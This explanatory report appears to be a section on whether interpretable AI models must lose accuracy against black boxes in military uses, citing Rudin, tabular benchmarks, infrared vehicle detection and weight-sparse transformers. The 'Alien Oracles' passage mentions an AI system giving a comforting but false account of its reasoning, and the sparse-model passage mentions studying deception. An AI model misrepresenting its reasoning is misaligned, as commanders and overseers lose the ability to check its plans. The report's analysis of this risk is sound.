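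The restriction must also suit the data. ProtoPNet scored 21 points lower than a black box on radar images, while a network that learned vehicle parts outperformed the black boxes on a harder radar test. Neither part of the error covers distribution shift, in which the data in use differ from the training data. Such a shift adds further error, and an interpretable model may help if it lets a developer notice that the model relies on the background before the background changes.

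### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises DARPA's chart because it plots no data, and asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Her case is strongest for structured data, that is, tables of meaningful measurements such as a person's age or a vehicle's speed. She reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally on such data once developers have prepared it well. For images, she accepts that deep learning brought major gains and argues only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Much military data is imagery, which her claim about structured data doesn't cover, but that claim could apply to maintenance records, radar tracks or network traffic logs.

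One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. On data from a Florida county, a list of three if-then rules using only age, sex and past offences had rates of correct and false alarms similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is easier than matching the best available black box. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did about as well as interpretable ones at the same task.

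Her work on New York City's electrical grid suggests that interpretability can improve performance by exposing problems in the data. The task was to predict failures from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models they found were simple. A comparison on fixed data would have missed that improvement. Similarly, developers who saw that their model recognised tanks by the ground at one test range could collect pictures from other places.

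Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. What she calls a Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand.

Suppose the best model identifies 282 of 300 test vehicles (94%) and another identifies 279 (93%). A different sample of 300 vehicles would typically move either figure by more than a point, so the developer has no good reason to prefer the first model on accuracy alone. Many models will fall within such a margin when data are scarce, so the argument applies better to small military datasets than to large civilian ones.

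The argument has gaps, some of which Rudin acknowledges. It suggests that an interpretable model is likely to exist in the set but doesn't show how to find it, which can be very hard. More data also shrinks the set, because differences between models that once looked like chance become clear. In the large-data example above, the interpretable model is 2.3 points behind and might no longer qualify. Models that look equally good on 300 test vehicles may also perform very differently on a battlefield, so the developer still has to test the interpretable one there.

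Rudin's own method for finding simple models puts a price on complexity. It looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

where size is, for example, the number of end points in a decision tree, and λ is the error the developer will accept to make the tree one end point smaller. With λ = 0.01, a tree with 5 end points and a 12% error scores 0.17, and a tree with 12 end points and an 8% error scores 0.20. The method picks the smaller tree, although it makes more mistakes on the training data. On new data the gap may shrink or disappear, since the larger tree may have fitted accidents of the training set. Rudin's position is consistent with this: a trade-off can exist within one family of models, while a well-chosen small model still matches the best black box.

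Rudin's argument is harder to apply to language models. In *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), Rudin and her co-authors still prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they write that many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### Comparisons outside defence

Researchers have compared interpretable models and black boxes most thoroughly on tables of civilian data. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Whether this loss is small depends on the task. If guessing is right 50% of the time and a complex model is right 95% of the time, a simple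 model with 90% of the complex model's improvement over guessing is right 90.5% of the time. Its error rate is 9.5%, nearly double the complex model's 5%.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Combinations of many models were more accurate than interpretable models, such as single decision trees or rule lists, but the difference was limited.

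The size of the loss also depends on which interpretable model the researcher picks. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the members of each class without raising false alarms. Four of the datasets show how much the results vary:

| Dataset (paper's abbreviation) | Best black box | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
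|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, nearly matched the best black box on CR but did poorly on CA, where a decision tree did well. A researcher who tried only logistic regression would have reported a large trade-off on CA. XNNTab, the paper's own model, came close to the best black box on most of the datasets but scored 0.064 lower on CO. It is a neural network with features that people can interpret, so whether it counts as fully readable is debatable.

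Generalized additive models are a compromise between simple formulas and black boxes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that they let each measurement affect the output through a curve of any shape. For an aircraft, the model might compute

score = f₁(speed) + f₂(altitude) + f₃(heading)

and an analyst could look at a graph of each curve. The curve for speed could rise and then fall, which a single weight could not represent. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of these models and dispute the assumption that interpretable models predict less well.

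Such models may be harder to interpret than they look. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, points out that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, and urges caution in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Suppose every vehicle in a dataset is twice as long as it is wide. A model that scores each vehicle by its length then gives the same results as one that scores it by twice its width. An analyst would conclude that the first model relies only on length and the second only on width. The two models would disagree on a vehicle with different proportions.

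In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both how accurate models were and how well people understood them. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and records of 21,613 houses in Washington state to predict which would sell for at least $645,000. In both cases the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best interpretable model 88%.

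A measure closer to the practical task gave a different result for houses. Tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the measure was the share of the top-ranked quarter that were truly expensive. The best black box scored 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. Across about 5,400 inspections, using the interpretable model would mean roughly 380 more wasted visits. An intelligence cell that can examine only the top few hundred detections has a similar limit, and overall accuracy would not reveal this difference between models. For students, the best black box and the best interpretable model both scored 77%.

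Bell and colleagues then showed models to 336 people who worked in education or property, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Overall, the results for black boxes and interpretable models did not differ significantly, but people found the interpretable models more confusing. Many people who were shown a decision tree named the feature at the top, even when another mattered more.

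This is a useful warning against assuming that people understand readable models, but the test favored the black boxes. Every participant saw a summary of which features mattered most to the model, so the answer to one of the questions was already on the screen. Participants also saw a random forest rather than the most accurate black box. The random forest scored 78% on the ranking test for houses, no better than the decision tree. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people understood the model that gave the seven-point advantage.

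### Explanations that improved a black box

Explanations can sometimes increase accuracy. DARPA's programme produced an example called Guided Zoom, developed at the University of California, Berkeley. A network classifies an image, and an explanation method finds the regions it relied on. The software compares this evidence with the evidence the network used for each class during training, and can then correct the first answer. Turek reported these results for a standard 101-layer network:

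| Photographs | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

Turek said the method worked especially well on classes that look very similar, such as subtly different variants of an aircraft. This would be useful to an armed force, but some of the gain may come simply from running the network again on an enlarged part of the image. Comparing the method with zooming in on random regions would help show how much of the gain depends on the choice of region. The network also remains a black box, so the operator gets a better answer without necessarily understanding it.

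When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that explainability can improve performance, although they had initially assumed the opposite. They reasoned that training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from. An image labelled only "tank" provides one fact, whereas labels for the turret, tracks and gun barrel provide three more and may make the network less likely to rely on the background. They added that this may not hold in every case and that researchers still had to learn when it does.

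The infrared study by Mital and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute in London and the US Army Research Laboratory, is closer to military use. They trained a detector to find eight types of vehicle at night, then tested it on images taken from unfamiliar angles, roughly perpendicular to those in the real training images. The detector's mean average precision was 90.0% when trained on real images alone. Adding 9,000 synthetic images from a game engine, which included the missing views, raised it to 94.6%.

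The synthetic images made some confusions worse, so the researchers used SHAP heat maps to find out why. When the detector mistook a civilian sport utility vehicle (SUV) for a BTR-70 armoured carrier, it was relying on the SUV's hot bonnet, which resembled the carrier's hot exhaust when the two vehicles faced different ways. The researchers made the rear of the synthetic SUV more realistic, so that the detector would rely on it more. Mistakes of this kind fell from 57 to 24.

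For a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, they did the reverse and made the hot engine panel unrealistically dark in the synthetic images, because it also looked like the carrier's exhaust. The detector learned to rely on the panel less. Each change alone raised the score to 95.7%, and both together raised it to 96.1%, averaged over four training runs.

Of the total gain of 6.1 points, 4.6 came from the synthetic images and 1.5 from the changes based on the heat maps. The 1.5 points may overstate the benefit of the heat maps. The researchers examined test images when looking for the causes of mistakes, so their changes may suit those images better than new ones. They also didn't compare their changes with those an engineer might have made from the misclassified pictures alone. Adjusting each vehicle took considerable time and expertise. Still, the study shows that heat maps can be useful in development,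 where a faulty map does limited harm because the developer retrains the detector and checks the result.

### Language models with most connections removed

The clearest measured trade-off comes from language models. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections and a researcher could trace them.

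For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining parts, which they call a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. One unit detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later step copied that information to the end of the text.

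This is a much stronger explanation than a heat map, because the researchers could use it to predict failures. Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying the readable model helped to find a weakness in models whose workings could not be read.

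For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both readability and prediction, so a developer can recover some lost ability by using more computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model took a week to train, a comparable sparse one would take about two to nineteen years on the same equipment.

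Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models, though better methods may reduce the disadvantage. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later paper, found that people can explain many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. For now, an armed force that wants a leading language model for planning cannot buy an interpretable equivalent. It could perhaps use a sparse model to study one important behaviour of an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues propose this for behaviours such as deception, and have early results from linking the two kinds of model on simple coding tasks.

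### Strategies that nobody can explain

Some military writers argue that people won't be able to explain the best AI advice. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced systems to find strategies that people would not, and argue that commanders will find more creative strategies harder to understand. If so, a force that insisted on explanations would reject its best plans, and could lose to an enemy that didn't.

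The main example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it proved decisive. Another example is General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant took the city after cutting his army loose from its supply lines, which his subordinate William Sherman thought reckless.

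Both examples show that a good plan can surprise experts, but a surprising plan can still be explained. Grant knew why he was leaving his supply lines, and Sherman understood the plan well enough to object to it. In Go, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can test its ideas in millions of complete games, so there is strong evidence for a strange move that wins in those games. A simulated war, however, depends on guesses about the enemy's forces, morale and intentions, and a plan might look brilliant only because one of those guesses is wrong. The staff have no chance to find that mistake if the plan is unexplained.

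A useful explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the computer's calculations. A commander could ask what assumptions the plan depends on, how much fuel it needs, what the enemy would have to do to defeat it, and how it compares with the obvious alternative in repeated simulations. People can check these answers even if they would never have thought of the plan. Hill and Blair are right that a system could give a comforting but false account of its reasoning, and that a commander in a hurry might not notice, which is a reason to check the plan's consequences instead of relying on the system's stated reasons.

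Hill and Blair propose replacing explanations with agreement between several independently developed AI systems, much as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data before they shoot. If the systems agree, the commander can act, and if they disagree, a person investigates. The benefit depends on how independent the systems are. If three systems each make serious mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of one another, all three will be wrong together in only 0.1% of cases. If they learned from similar data and share a weakness that causes serious mistakes in 5% of cases, all three will be wrong together at least that often.

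Requiring systems to agree would also tend to favour conventional plans over the original ones the proposal is meant to protect, because other systems may well not find a truly original plan. When the systems disagree, the person choosing between their plans needs a reason to prefer one, which brings back the need for an explanation. Artillery crews can compare their figures because physics determines a correct answer, but two good campaign plans may have little in common.

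Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, there would be a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy on those tasks, however much developers spent on computing. But Hill and Blair do not show that any current military planning task is of this kind, and people could judge whether the machine-generated plans in the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment were viable.

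### What a fair comparison requires

To measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model for a particular military task, a tester has to give the interpretable and black-box models the same data and similar tuning, and use up-to-date methods for both. The tester should also try several interpretable designs, since results on civilian tabular data show that one can do badly where another succeeds. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and moving to more complex ones only when the measured gain justifies it.

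A comparison should test both models under the conditions expected in use, including new terrain, weather and sensor angles. The measure of success should reflect the task, as the ranking test for tax inspections did. If missing a launcher is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the comparison should weight a miss ten times as heavily.

Testers should check whether a small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images and disagree on 50 of them, with the black box right on 30 and the interpretable model right on 20. The black box is one percentage point more accurate, but 50 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Neural networks also vary from one training run to the next, so testers should train each network several times.

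A comparison on fixed data leaves out the improvement that Rudin's team achieved in New York. To include it, the tester could give two teams the same budget and deadline. One team would use a black box with heat maps and the other an interpretable model, and both could correct their data before a final test on images that neither had seen. This would cost more than a comparison on fixed data, but it would measure the performance of the system an armed force would receive.

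Interpretability needs measuring as well. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the existence of a trade-off as still contentious and notes that researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability. Counting rules or weights is easy, but models that looked simple on paper often confused Bell and colleagues' participants. Tests with trained operators would be better evidence, but they are rare even in civilian research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading conferences and found that only 11% included a study with users.

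Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would make such comparisons more common. Her stricter version would forbid the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A defence ministry could put either rule in a contract, but a contractor selling a black box has little reason to build a strong interpretable model to compete with it. An independent laboratory with access to the training data would be a better choice to build that model.
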